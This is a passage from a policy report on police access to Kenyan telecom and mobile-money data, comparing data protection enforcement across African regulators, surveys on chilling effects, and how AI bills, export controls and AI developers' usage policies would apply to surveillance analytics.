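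The KSh 9.9 million total is almost twice the largest fine the ODPC could impose and about a third of all the compensation it ordered in 2025. But giving the same award to each of the 11.5 million subscribers reportedly affected would cost more than KSh 10 trillion, which no Kenyan company could pay.

The reasoning might also extend to the police officers in Safaricom's liaison office. If the duty to protect customers' data cannot be delegated, Safaricom would struggle to argue that only the officer who ran an unlawful search was responsible for it. No court has decided this, and a statute authorising the search would change the answer.

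### Regulators in Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa

| | Kenya | Nigeria | Ghana | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | ODPC | Nigeria Data Protection Commission | Data Protection Commission | Information Regulator |
| Appointment | President, with the National Assembly's approval | President | President appoints the board; a minister may give policy directions | President, on the National Assembly's recommendation |
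| Maximum penalty for a large company | KSh 5 million | 2% of annual revenue | Modest criminal fines | R10 million |
| Largest known penalty | KSh 5 million, Oppo | $32.8 million, Meta, later settled | None of similar size publicly known | R5 million, Department of Justice |
| Action against a state body | No publicly known penalty | Investigated a leak of national identity data | No publicly known penalty | Fined two departments; ordered the police to comply |

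Nigeria has been the toughest on large companies. Its 2023 law caps fines at ₦10 million or 2% of annual revenue, whichever is greater. The data protection commission fined Meta in February 2025 over its use of Nigerians' data for advertising, then settled that October. The commission has done less to enforce the law against the state. It opened an inquiry in 2024 after websites were found selling people's identity details, but no penalty on the national identity agency is publicly known.

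Ghana passed its data protection law in 2012, well before Kenya, but its commission has been known mainly for registering organisations and urging them to comply. A private lawyer brought the lawsuit that stopped the contact-tracing order.

South Africa is the clearest example of an African data protection regulator acting against the state. In 2023 the Information Regulator fined the Department of Justice R5 million for ignoring an enforcement notice. The department had let its security software licences lapse before a ransomware attack. The regulator also served a notice on the police that year, after officers shared the personal details of rape victims on WhatsApp. Late in 2024 it fined the education department for its plan to publish school-leaving results in newspapers, but a court overturned that decision a year later.

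Funding probably doesn't explain why South Africa acted and Kenya did not. Kenya's ODPC had KSh 860.3 million (about $6.7 million) in the year to June 2025, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* (2025). South Africa's regulator has worked with a similar sum, roughly R100 million a year. Extending the comparison to Nigeria and Ghana would require their regulators' budgets.

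The law is a more likely reason. South Africa exempts policing and national security only to the extent that other legislation adequately safeguards the data. South African police who claim the exemption must identify those safeguards, whereas Kenyan police can cite their mandate. Even so, the South African regulator's cases against the state concerned leaks, poor security and publication. It is not known to have punished anyone for bogus section 205 subpoenas, and journalists had to challenge the interception law themselves.

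### Is enforcement weaker against the state?

In Kenya, the evidence supports the common complaint that data protection regulators are weak against the state, but not the accompanying claim that they are strong against companies. The ODPC's known penalties fell on private businesses, while judges imposed the main restraints on state data projects. But a lender can treat a fine of a few million shillings as a cost of doing business, and customers got more from Safaricom in one lawsuit than the ODPC could have fined it.

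Even an impartial regulator would produce this pattern if it depended on complaints. People know when a lender messages their relatives about a debt, but they rarely find out that a detective has read their call records, so the ODPC's ordinary caseload is bound to consist mostly of cases against companies.

That explanation became much weaker after Nation's investigation in October 2024, and weaker still after the testimony in Mokaya's trial, because the Commissioner no longer needed a victim to tell her there was something to investigate. She may have had good reason to wait once the matter was before the High Court in 2026, but by then the allegations had been public for more than a year.

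The ODPC stresses cooperation. In a July 2026 bulletin, it describes a "balanced approach that combines collaboration with enforcement" (ODPC, 2026), and Kassait recommends open-door engagement and compliance in practical, incremental steps. She told Capital FM that when her office first wrote to institutions, some replied, "Who are you?" Persuasion was a sensible way to start with organisations that had never heard of the law. It is less suited to searches that police conduct in secret, because the police have no reason to change if nobody checks.

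The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre cites an interview in which Kassait discussed regulating more than a million enterprises. In 2024/25 the ODPC carried out 46 audits and inspections and reviewed 76 impact assessments. At that rate, auditing a million enterprises once would take over 20,000 years. This limited capacity is a reason to begin with the companies that hold the most data, and Safaricom would be among the first.

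The office also depends on the government it is supposed to check. According to its annual report, the Treasury releases the office's funds late, through the state department for information technology. The Act requires the Commissioner to act independently and limits her to a single six-year term, so she has no need to please the president to be reappointed. But the minister who oversees the sector decides on national security certificates, and under section 12, recommendations for the Commissioner's removal go to the Cabinet Secretary.

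Kassait's term ended in November 2026, and Parliament has approved Lydia Chelagat Sitienei as her successor, Capital FM reported on 2 December. According to Capital FM, Sitienei proposed camera-free zones in churches at her vetting and argued that attending a service does not mean consenting to appear in a broadcast. She was previously legal director of the Communications Authority, according to Njaaga's *Ruto nominates Lydia Chelagat as new Data Commissioner*. Her knowledge of the industry and its laws could help her audit operators. She will also have to handle complaints about her former employer, which is still appealing against the ruling that struck down its handset register.

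## Surveys and interviews on how people respond

Most people never find out whether a detective has read their call records, so their behavior depends on what they suspect. Interviews and surveys can show what people suspect and how they respond, but they are weak evidence of what the police did.

### What Kenyan activists told Amnesty

Amnesty International's *This fear, everyone is feeling it* (2025) draws on interviews and focus groups with 31 activists aged 18 to 28 and seven older ones. Researchers met some of them in Nairobi, Mombasa and Kisumu in March 2025 and spoke to others online between February and September. The younger activists had all joined the 2024 protests, and included students, feminists, LGBTI activists, climate campaigners and members of community groups in poor neighbourhoods. Amnesty sought a range of causes rather than a cross-section of Kenyans. The 31 exclude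 anyone whom fear kept away from the protests altogether, so the study may miss the people most affected.

All 31 said they had changed how they posted online. Some avoided certain topics or watched their language, and others left platforms entirely. An activist in Mombasa said protesters avoided Safaricom because "they will share your data, your location". A member of a Nairobi focus group said, "We were told that Safaricom was involved, maybe they track you," which suggests that some of the belief came from what people had been told. The Nairobi discussion took place almost five months after Nation's investigation, so activists who agreed may have heard the same news.

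Fear also led some activists into riskier habits. Amnesty found them using basic keypad phones and unencrypted calls and messages because they distrusted their devices. A basic phone is harder to infect with spyware, but the operator keeps a record of every ordinary call or text. These activists may have given Safaricom more data about themselves than if they had stayed on an encrypted app.

Amnesty's claims about surveillance rest on very different kinds of evidence.

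| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Safaricom helped covert police units find protesters, whom they then abducted | Activists' beliefs, for which Amnesty cites four interviews and one focus group |
| Captors phoned Bernard Kavuli to generate location data before they seized him | His affidavit describes suspicious calls; Amnesty suggests the purpose |
| Someone was monitoring activists' phone lines | One activist's account of diverted calls and another's of network faults |
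| Police obtained David Mokaya's data without a court order | Testimony in court |

The suggestion about Kavuli is technically plausible, because a call to a phone normally creates a record that shows which mast the phone was using. The caller would still need access to that record, and might only have wanted to know whether Kavuli would answer. Amnesty called the search in Mokaya's case "triangulation", which goes further than the reported testimony about past records.

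Phone tracking was only one of these activists' fears. Nine of the 31 had received violent threats in private messages during the 2024 protests, and paid accounts on X ran smear campaigns. Kenya's national human rights commission counted 82 abductions or disappearances between June and December 2024. Amnesty cites a survey in which Kenyan bloggers named prosecution under the cybercrimes law as one of the main threats to their work. The interviews are good evidence that activists censored themselves, but they can't show how much of that was due to phone records.

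### How the authorities and Safaricom replied

The Interior Cabinet Secretary, Kipchumba Murkomen, told Amnesty International that the government does not sanction harassment or violence against anyone. The National Intelligence Service said it was aware of the allegations and would advise the relevant authorities on its findings. The ODPC affirmed its commitment to the constitution. None of these replies, as Amnesty reports them, addresses whether police used operators' data to find protesters.

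Safaricom's lawyers repeated that the company shares data lawfully and denied that it could track phones live. They wrote that access requires appropriate legal instruments or "other clearly defined circumstances permitted by law". This wording is broader than the company's October 2024 statement, which mentioned only court orders. It could cover an emergency request or a statutory notice. The lawyers declined to discuss the testimony in Mokaya's case while it was before the courts. They did not answer Amnesty's question about whether Safaricom had investigated the allegations.

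Safaricom, Kenya's largest advertiser, had also withdrawn all its advertising from Nation's publisher after the 2024 investigation. Safaricom's lawyers called this "a lawful exercise of commercial discretion" and denied that it was a punishment. Whatever the motive, other editors could reasonably conclude that reporting on Safaricom's dealings with the police might lose them its advertising, which could discourage coverage even if nobody is reading journalists' call records.

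### The calls to leave Safaricom

Protesters first called for a mass boycott in June 2024, after internet connections slowed on the day demonstrators entered parliament. Network monitors measured a nationwide drop in connectivity of nearly 40%. Safaricom blamed undersea cable failures, while Access Now suspected a deliberate disruption.

After the abductions in December 2024, some government critics announced that they had given up their Safaricom lines and again urged others to do the same, according to Semafor's *Kenya's Safaricom faces abductions backlash* (2025). Willie Oeba, a performer and leading figure in the protests, said that relatives of abducted people were thinking of leaving Safaricom but were unsure of the alternatives. On X, people shared memes that renamed the company "Suffericom".

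Subscriber totals show no sign of a mass departure from Safaricom. Semafor put the company's base at 47 million and its market share at 65% in January 2025. Safaricom's Kenyan customer total reached 57.9 million by the end of its latest financial year, and its share of SIM subscriptions was almost 70% in June 2026. These figures come from different sources and may not count customers in the same way, but the later ones are higher for both customers and market share.

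M-Pesa lost market share and its rival Airtel gained marginally, according to a mid-October 2024 Kenyan Wall Street report that Amnesty cites. The report appeared two weeks before Nation's investigation, so the investigation cannot explain the drop. The June calls might have contributed, but so might ordinary competition.

A small boycott could go unnoticed in these totals. If 100,000 people had left, they would have been about 0.2% of 47 million subscribers, and the growth since then would have hidden the loss. People can also keep a Safaricom SIM for M-Pesa and make sensitive calls on another network, so Safaricom loses calls but no subscriber. A better test would be how many customers transferred their numbers to a rival each month, or how many minutes existing customers spent on calls.

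### What Afrobarometer asked about monitoring

Afrobarometer, a research network that surveys people face to face across Africa, has asked directly about state monitoring. Respondents choose between two statements:

- The state should have the power to watch what people say to one another privately, including by mobile phone, so that it can stop anyone planning violence.
- People are entitled to private conversations and messages that no state agency reads or listens to.

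Afrobarometer (2021) asked 2,400 Kenyans in 2019 to choose between monitoring and privacy, and they split almost evenly. Monitoring was supported by 1,192 people and privacy by 1,167, a gap of about one percentage point, which is smaller than the survey's margin of error of about two points. Some 71% agreed "very strongly" with one side or the other.

The table gives the share of respondents who chose monitoring in each of five countries between 2019 and 2020. The other countries' answers come from *Government should monitor private communication vs right to privacy* in the International Household Survey Network's catalogue and from the World Bank's page of the same name. These answers are raw counts that the researchers had not weighted to match each population, so small differences mean little.

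| Country | Interviews | For monitoring | Of these, very strongly | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 2020 | About 2,400 | 54% | 25% | IHSN |
| Kenya, 2019 | 2,400 | 50% | 35% | Afrobarometer |
| Ghana, 2019 | 2,400 | 42% | 26% | IHSN |
| Namibia, 2019 | 1,200 | 38% | 17% | IHSN |
| Botswana, 2019 | 1,200 | 34% | 23% | World Bank |

Percentages in the fourth column are shares of everyone interviewed.

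In an earlier round, 53% chose privacy and 43% chose monitoring, according to combined data for 34 countries (Afrobarometer, 2020). BusinessTech's *One third of South Africans are willing to let government listen* reports the same result and lower support for monitoring in South Africa. More than two-thirds chose privacy in Zimbabwe, Gabon and Sudan, according to The Independent (Uganda)'s *Repression increasing across Africa*, but only about a third or fewer did in Tanzania and Senegal.

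These answers show that many Africans accept some surveillance for safety, and campaigners should not assume the public is on their side. But the question doesn't specify whether a judge must approve the monitoring, and the purpose it gives, preventing violence, is one few people would oppose. In Ethiopia, interviewers first read out an introduction about giving up freedom for security. The privacy option mentions reading and listening, so it is about the content of communications. Someone could object to police listening to her calls and still accept a search of her call records, or the reverse.

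Afrobarometer did not ask about monitoring in Kenya in 2024, according to its list of questions (Afrobarometer, 2025). The interviews ended that May, so they would have missed the effect of the protests anyway. Later that year, Afrobarometer surveyed internet users by phone in seven countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, and found that 52% were worried about their personal data online. That survey was about cybersecurity, so respondents may have been worried about fraudsters rather than the police.

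### What villagers in Togo worried about

Surveys about the state may also miss the people whose curiosity worries respondents most. After their phone interviews in rural Togo, Kahn and colleagues spent seven weeks in three villages in 2023 and asked 32 people about privacy. They showed 15 of them laminated pictures representing mobile money, calls, texts and locations to explain what phone data contains. They also read 13 participants invented stories in which the government used such data, helpfully in two and harmfully in two.

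People most often wanted to hide financial information. Without prompting, 14 of the 32 said that exposure would bring shame, nine feared jealousy and six feared losing control over their own decisions. One woman had told only her brother-in-law that she could not feed her family for three days. A man said he would not tell his in-laws about his plan to build a house until the house was finished, in case envious people tried to stop him. Seven people said they would not mind distant bodies such as the government having the same information.

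For people with these worries, Safaricom's decision to hide phone numbers in M-Pesa messages may matter more than a rule about court orders. Still, the villagers, like privacy experts, wanted to prevent harmful uses of phone data.

Several things may have made the villagers sound more relaxed about the state than they were. Many at first thought the researchers worked for Novissi, the government's cash-transfer programme, and village officials helped to recruit them. Only 15% of Togolese feel completely free to say what they think (Okello, Appiah and Asunka, 2026, *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa*). The researchers offered to let everyone talk off the record, and nobody accepted. That could mean people felt comfortable, or that they did not trust the offer.

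### Feeling watched and being watched

People can be watched without knowing it, and they can feel watched when nobody is looking at their records. A police officer collected six months of the South African journalist Athandiwe Saba's records without her knowledge, so the surveillance gave her no reason at the time to change what she wrote. A Kenyan activist who believes Safaricom is tracking her might stop posting even if nobody has ever looked up her number.

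Lawyers call this second result a *chilling effect*, in which people give up lawful speech or protest because they fear the consequences. It can occur without proof of tracking, because people act on how likely they think the consequences are and how bad they would be. For example, an activist who thinks there is only a 2% chance that a post will lead to her abduction may still be sensible to stay silent, and news that the police have obtained one student's records without an order could raise her estimate.

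One objection to relying on chilling effects is that exaggeration can also cause fear. Campaigners who describe a prototype as a working police tool may frighten people more than the evidence justifies, and Safaricom can fairly say that it is not responsible for every rumour. But Safaricom could correct exaggerated claims by letting an auditor examine its access logs, and Amnesty is right that Safaricom's failure to investigate adds to the fear. If the rumours are true, reassuring people would be dangerous, and the searches would have to stop.

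People can also feel free in countries where they have good reason to be careful. According to 2024/2025 figures in Okello and colleagues, about 88% of Tanzanians felt at least somewhat free to say what they think, compared with 73% of Kenyans, 66% of South Africans and 50% of Nigerians. Yet Tanzania is the only one of the four that Freedom House rates Not Free, and its authorities had secretly tracked an opposition politician. The interviews there took place in 2024, before the violence that followed the 2025 election. Some Tanzanians may not have known the risks, and others may have been too cautious to tell an interviewer that they were afraid.

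### How to measure it better

Just before the 2024 protests in Kenya, Afrobarometer asked 2,400 people there whether they felt free to speak, whether they had posted about politics on social media and whether they had attended a demonstration. Asking the same questions again would show how much had changed since then, though not why. Afrobarometer also asks people who they think is sponsoring the survey. If those who name the government report much more freedom than everyone else, fear is probably distorting the answers.

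A *list experiment* can reduce that distortion. Interviewers read half the sample four ordinary statements, such as "I bought airtime this week", and ask only how many are true. The other half hear the same four plus "I avoided a political call or payment because someone might be watching". If the first group averages 1.6 and the second 1.9, about 30% of people avoided a call or payment for that reason, but nobody had to admit it individually. The disadvantage is lower precision. With 1,200 people in each half, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error is around eight points.

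Separating the fear of phone tracking from the fear of abduction is harder. One approach is to compare customers of different operators before and after news that concerns only one of them, such as the testimony about Safaricom in September 2025. Suppose the share of customers who discuss politics by phone fell from 40% to 30% at Safaricom and from 40% to 36% at Airtel. The four-point drop at Airtel would reflect fears shared by both groups, and the extra six points at Safaricom would be a rough estimate of the effect of the news. That estimate would probably be too low, because many Kenyans have SIMs from both companies and the news could make Airtel's customers nervous too.

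Operators' records would show changes in behaviour more accurately than people's memories, but operators would have to give researchers the data that people are afraid of sharing. Weekly totals of calls or small donations would be enough for many comparisons without identifying anyone.

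## How AI rules apply to analytics on telecom and payment data

Suppose a Kenyan operator buys fraud software from a British supplier. The two companies adapt it so that police can enter a phone number and read that customer's call and payment records. Later they add a function that suggests suspects by listing other customers whose movements, calls or payments connect them to the number entered. Safaricom's system for police searches resembles the first adaptation. The "Find my Friends" prototype resembles the second, although there is no evidence that police ever used it.

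Four questions show how much any AI rule would change in this test case:

1. Does it cover the tool?
2. Who is responsible?
3. What must happen before police use it?
4. Who can stop it?

Whether an AI law applies can depend on how the software works. It could use a trained model, or a program that counts shared phone masts under rules a person wrote. An innocent customer whom the software flags is in the same danger either way, but some laws cover only the trained model.

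### Kenya's AI strategy

The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), which Kenya's information ministry published in March 2025, is a plan for investment, skills and future laws, so it places no duties on the operator, the supplier or the police. It lists public concern that AI could be exploited for surveillance, but also names security among the sectors where the government wants more AI. The police tool would further that goal despite the public concern, and the strategy leaves the conflict to later legislation.

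The drafters also ranked interested groups by how closely to involve them. AI developers "must be involved", while regulators, including the data protection office (ODPC), should be kept informed. Their list of regulators leaves out the Independent Policing Oversight Authority. Public respondents to the ministry's online survey wanted more scrutiny than this. Most called for transparency in AI decisions, and demand was strong for independent bodies to oversee AI projects.

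### What the AI Bill would require

The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu, comes much closer to regulating the test case. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, by the law firm Oraro, reproduces the bill's clauses with comments, and the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) summarises them.

| Question | Answer for the test case | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the tool? | Yes for suggested suspects, because the definition of AI includes "algorithmic systems, or other methods" that infer recommendations. Probably not for a plain search. | 2 |
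| Who is responsible? | The supplier as "provider" and the police as "deployer". The operator could be either. | 2, 26, 34 |
| What must happen before use? | A risk assessment, a human rights impact assessment and human oversight, if the tool is "high-risk" | 26 |
| Who can stop it? | A new AI Commissioner, through enforcement notices | 11 |

The Bill's best feature for this purpose is its definition of AI, which would cover a co-movement search even if a programmer wrote every rule. The police therefore could not escape the law by choosing simpler software. Unlike the Data Protection Act, the Bill has no exemption for policing or national security, and clause 34 requires public bodies to comply. Kenyans could learn that the tool existed from a public register of high-risk systems.

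The high-risk label, however, depends on regulations. Clause 25 names security and finance as critical sectors, but the Cabinet Secretary responsible for technology must first prescribe the high-risk categories. The Bill bans systems of "unacceptable risk" without listing any, and regulations can create exceptions to the related offence. A minister could therefore ban systems that score people as suspects but exempt the police.

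The Bill also has no rule for software whose purpose changes. The operator could assess the fraud system properly at purchase, then argue that the police function is only an update. The Commissioner must review assessments of public-sector systems, but no clause requires the police to wait for the review.

Other clauses would cause trouble in practice:

- Deployers must keep records of a high-risk system's inputs for at least five years. The inputs here are call and payment records, and Safaricom has told a court that it keeps call data for only 90 days. On a literal reading, a safeguard would create a much longer archive of people's movements.
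- Clause 28 requires disclosure to everyone the system affects. A co-movement search compares thousands of customers, so the police would certainly ask for an exemption. A general notice that the tool exists would be workable, but individual notices during an investigation would not.
- The penalties apply to offences "under section 34", but the offences are in clause 35. A defence lawyer would notice.
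- The offence of skipping an assessment applies to whoever deploys the system. A British supplier that only delivers software might avoid it.

If Parliament corrected the numbering, a person who deployed the tool without an assessment could face a fine of up to KSh 5 million, two years in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for Safaricom, but executives would take the prison term more seriously, because directors who knew of the offence and failed to exercise due diligence would also be guilty.

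### Why Kenya still has no AI law

The Senate published the Bill on 19 February 2026 and gave it a first reading on 2 April. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page on Mzalendo's tracker of Kenyan legislation, lists it as awaiting a second reading. Ngugi (2026) reported in October, in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, that the Senate's technology committee had rejected it. The senators thought that heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance work would drive local developers out of the market. Whitehead (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, that the committee had advised the Senate not to proceed until Kenya has a national AI policy.

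Some accounts of the Bill, including Ngugi's, also mention an AI Authority and fines linked to turnover. Neither appears in the clauses that Oraro reproduces or in the Senate's digest, so some of the opposition may be to provisions that are not in the published text.

Kenya's government has drafted an AI policy. allAfrica's *Govt Opens Public Participation On Kenya's AI Policy* (2026) reported the consultation on 28 July, and Ngugi's *Kenya AI Policy Draft Released for Public Consultation* (2026) gave 4 August as the closing date. The policy would not bind the police even after the government adopts it. For now, an operator could turn on a feature that suggests suspects without breaking any AI-specific law, although the constitution and the Data Protection Act would still apply.

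Three activists tried to close the gap by asking the High Court in Kerugoya to stop the state from deploying "high-risk" AI until the court decided their petition (Walter, 2026, *Petitioners in court to stop deployment of high-risk AI systems in Kenya*). Nation's *Case seeking to compel State to develop AI framework certified urgent* lists law enforcement among the uses they complained about. Justice Edward Muriithi accepted that the case was urgent but would not issue so broad an order before hearing the government. He had little choice, since the petition named no particular system and an order could have stopped useful software as well as harmful software.

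### Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa

None of these countries has an AI statute that would clearly stop the tool, but their data protection laws already give people some protection against automated decisions.

| Country | AI policy or bill | Closest binding rule | Weakness in a police case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | A national strategy drafted in 2024; a digital economy bill, before lawmakers in early 2026, with impact assessments for high-risk AI | Data Protection Act 2023: impact assessments and limits on solely automated decisions | Exempts criminal investigations from most of the duties on data controllers |
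| Ghana | A strategy for 2023–2033 that proposes a Responsible AI Office; a draft Emerging Technologies Bill | Data Protection Act 2012: people can object to solely automated decisions | Broad exemptions for national security and for detecting crime |
| South Africa | A 2024 policy framework; ministers withdrew a fuller draft in April 2026 because some of its cited sources did not exist | Protection of Personal Information Act: limits on automated profiling, and prior authorisation for some data linking | Exempts policing where other legislation has adequate safeguards |

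South Africa's prior authorisation rule fits the test case best. An organisation needs the Information Regulator's permission before it uses identifiers, such as account numbers, for a new purpose to link its data with someone else's, and it must wait while the regulator investigates. The rule would probably cover an operator that adapted its fraud database to match customers against police files. Kenyan law is weaker here because a request counts as approved if the ODPC doesn't respond.

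The limits on automated decisions would restrict police less, because a detective still formally chooses whom to arrest. Police could comply by having an officer click "accept" on each of the software's suggestions.

### African Union and African Commission instruments

The African Union's (AU) Continental AI Strategy, adopted in 2024, encourages governments to apply and amend existing laws, including data protection laws, and then to fill the gaps. It creates no duties for operators and no office that could order the police to stop analysing telecom or payment data. A newer body, the Africa Public Interest AI Council, will give governments advice that is also non-binding. The advice will cover AI rules and data ownership, according to Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*

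The AU's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and data protection binds the states that ratify it. Under Article 10, a government that processes personal data for public security or criminal investigation must do so under a law or regulation, and must first take advice from the data protection authority. That would rule out a private arrangement between an operator and the police. Article 14 also limits decisions based solely on automated profiling. The convention took effect in June 2023 after fifteen countries had ratified it, including Ghana but not Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa.

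The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Charter, addresses surveillance more directly in Principle 41 of its 2019 declaration on freedom of expression. The Commission rejects the "indiscriminate and untargeted" collection, storage, analysis or sharing of people's communications. It permits targeted surveillance based on specific and reasonable suspicion, provided that a judge approves it beforehand, its scope is limited, and the person is notified afterwards.

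In the test case, Principle 41 would allow police to search one suspect's records under a court order. It would count against using software to suggest suspects, because the software has to analyse the records of people whom nobody suspects. A government could reply that call records are not "communications" because they contain no conversations. That reading would defeat much of the principle's purpose, given how much researchers have learned from such records. The Commission called for a study of AI and human rights in 2021 and repeated its concerns about mass surveillance in a 2023 resolution.

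The principle does not depend on the technology, so it would still apply if police replaced a trained model with a spreadsheet. Enforcement is weak because the Commission issues recommendations, usually after complainants have exhausted their own country's courts. Its declaration would matter most as guidance for a Kenyan judge interpreting the constitutional right to privacy.

### Export controls in Britain and the EU

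The supplier's own government could act before the software reached Kenya. Nation reported in 2024 that Britain did not regulate exports of machine learning and AI products for telecom operators, even when the police were the eventual users. Britain does not control AI exports as a category, but its control list has an entry for software that police use to analyse communications. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on that entry in 2019.

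Entry 5D001.e covers software specially designed or modified for law enforcement that does two things:

- It searches communications or their metadata by identifiers such as a phone number, using data obtained from an operator through a *handover interface*.
- It maps a target's network of contacts or tracks a target's movements from the results.

The fraud software alone would not fall under the entry, which also exempts software for billing or mobile payments. The police version is a closer match. The entry did not exist in 2012 or 2018, so Neural Technologies could not have breached it then, but a company exporting a similar tool today should ask whether it needs a licence.

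Whether the control applies would depend largely on the handover interface, which the control list defines as a connection through which police request data and receive only the results of a validated request. A portal that let officers search the whole database freely might not meet this definition. The less supervised tool could therefore be easier to export, which is the opposite of what a human rights control should achieve. Britain could fix this by extending the entry to any software that gives police these functions on operator data.

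If a licence is necessary, ministers must refuse it where there is a clear risk that the recipient would use the software for internal repression. They may not be neutral judges of that risk in Kenya. Nation notes that Britain announced a larger military presence there in 2021, and cites an earlier investigation by the news site Declassified UK, which found that the intelligence service MI6 had helped to identify and track targets in the country. Refusing a licence could cut off updates to software already installed, but would otherwise do little about it.

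An EU supplier would face the same list entry and a broader rule. Article 5 of the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods (products with both civilian and military or security uses) covers unlisted products specially designed for covert surveillance by extracting or analysing data from telecom systems. The national authority can require a licence if such a product may contribute to repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter whose own checks reveal such a use must notify the authority.

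The words "specially designed" are again a problem, because a supplier could sell an ordinary fraud package and let the operator's engineers add the police functions in Nairobi. Export control works best when the supplier builds the police tool itself, and the Kenyan evidence suggests Neural Technologies did.

### The EU AI Act and systems sold abroad

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates systems by purpose, so the same software would move between its categories as the companies adapted it.

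| Function | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| The operator scans for payment fraud | Not high-risk; the Act exempts financial fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring |
| Police look up one customer's records | Probably not AI |
| Software suggests associates of a known suspect | Probably high-risk, as profiling during a criminal investigation |
| Software scores people on their risk of offending, from their profiles alone | Banned |

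A co-movement search might fall outside the EU's AI Act because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only execute rules written by people. The Kenyan Bill would therefore cover a wider range of simple tools than the European law its drafters drew on.

Unlike the Kenyan Bill, the Act has a rule for changes of purpose. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. If the test case happened in France, the company that turned fraud software into a police tool would have to document and test the tool and arrange human oversight.

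These rules would not protect a Kenyan subscriber, because the EU AI Act applies to systems that companies sell or put into service in the EU, to organisations using AI there, and to foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. A Dutch company could sell the Kenyan police suspect-scoring software that it may not sell to the Dutch police. The European Parliament proposed in 2023 to stop EU companies from selling banned systems abroad, but the final text left that out.

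The Act's rule on outputs could apply if Kenyan police sent a name suggested by the software to a European force. Even then, the Act exempts foreign authorities that cooperate with EU police under an agreement with adequate safeguards. The EU can reasonably argue that its rules should stop at its borders, since Kenya's Parliament should decide how Kenyan police work. But a ban on exporting prohibited products would restrict the European seller, and Kenya could still build the software or buy it elsewhere.

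### AI developers' usage policies

If the operator added a language model so that detectives could ask questions in ordinary English, the model developer's terms would apply. The model would write the database queries, compare the results and summarise the likely suspects.

Anthropic's usage policy, effective September 2025, prohibits tracking a person's location or communications without consent and also prohibits predictive policing. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from personal traits or profiling. This closely follows the EU's prohibition, so a contract could bind a Kenyan customer of OpenAI to a similar rule even where EU law does not apply. Both policies cover scoring telecom or payment customers as criminals, and Anthropic's also covers tracking a person's phone.

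These terms bind the developer's customer, which might be the operator, the supplier or a company reselling access to the model. Wanjiru, the salon owner, could not sue under them if the software suggested her name. The developer has to find the breach and act, for example by closing the account.

An AI developer would find it hard to detect police surveillance through its model. A fraud analyst and a detective might both ask which accounts share a handset with a given number or were near it on Monday, and the developer could not tell from the request which of them was asking. The supplier could also send the model only the layout of the database and keep the records on the operator's computers, so the developer would never see them. A developer could demand more from customers in telecoms, such as a written list of users and purposes, audit rights, and a separate approval for police access,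 but those conditions would lose it some sales.

An AI developer can hold to a limit on surveillance under government pressure, as Anthropic did in early 2026. The US Defense Department pressed the company to allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its ban on mass domestic surveillance, and the administration told federal agencies to stop using its products. Kenyan subscribers have no comparable assurance, because that dispute concerned surveillance of Americans.

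The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot cut off a user by closing an account. Some open-weight licences restrict use, but a developer would have to discover the breach and sue to enforce them. Many strong models come with permissive licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which do not restrict what the model is used for. An operator could run one of these models on its own servers for police. The developer would be unable to see the system and would have no contract to enforce.

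Usage policies also cover only the language model. If the operator removed the model and kept the co-movement search, detectives would lose convenience but still get the list of suggested suspects.

### What Kenya should regulate first

Supporters of EU-style rules want duties to apply before a system goes into use. Their best argument from the test case is that a person cannot challenge a suggestion she never learns about, so an official should examine the tool before police use it, and the public should know it exists. TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) reports that the Kenyan Bill borrows heavily from the EU Act and that the Commissioner could inspect systems and training data.

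Critics argue that Kenya would be importing rules built for a different economy. According to Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, some policy specialists saw legislation as premature and shaped by the EU's model. The Standard's *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill* notes that most AI in Kenya consists of imported models adapted to local problems. A start-up that predicts crop yields poses much less risk than a multinational running facial recognition. Industry figures quoted in HapaKenya's *Kenya's proposed AI bill is a threat to innovation and freedom* (2026) add that Kenya already has the ODPC and the Communications Authority, and that more regulators would subject businesses to overlapping mandates.

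Concern for start-ups is a good reason to narrow the Bill, but a poor reason to leave this tool unregulated, because Safaricom and the police are not small developers. Parliament could begin by regulating only the AI that public bodies use to investigate, tax or refuse benefits to individuals.

The government's lack of capacity is a harder problem. The strategy reports a severe shortage of advanced AI specialists, and a new office would compete with the ODPC for the same people. An AI Commissioner who approved police tools without the staff to test them could make matters worse, because the police could cite the approval in court.

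Others would build on the constitution and the Data Protection Act. Kenyan courts have already stopped several systems without any AI law:

- Mwanaspoti's *Court freezes AI-powered radiology platform over patient safety, privacy fears* reports a ruling that a digital health service must meet the same licensing and patient-protection standards as any other provider.
- JURIST's *High Court suspends automated traffic fines system, testing due process rights* covers an order against a system that imposed immediate penalties on drivers.
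- allAfrica's *High Court Suspends $1.6bn Kenya-Us Health Cooperation Framework Over Data Privacy Concerns* describes a temporary halt to an agreement that involved sharing health data with the United States.

Campaign groups can bring such cases on behalf of other people. One issue in the Worldcoin judgment of May 2025 was whether an organisation could sue over other people's data without first going to the ODPC, and the campaigners won the case (Kenya Law, 2025).

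The systems in these cases were visible, however, because drivers receive their fines and governments announce their agreements. An innocent person flagged by police software may see only an ordinary arrest, or may never know that detectives looked at her. Litigation would work if an insider or a court witness revealed the tool, as happened with the police letter in David Mokaya's case, but by then the police could have been using it for years. The Data Protection Act's wide security exemptions would also make litigation harder.

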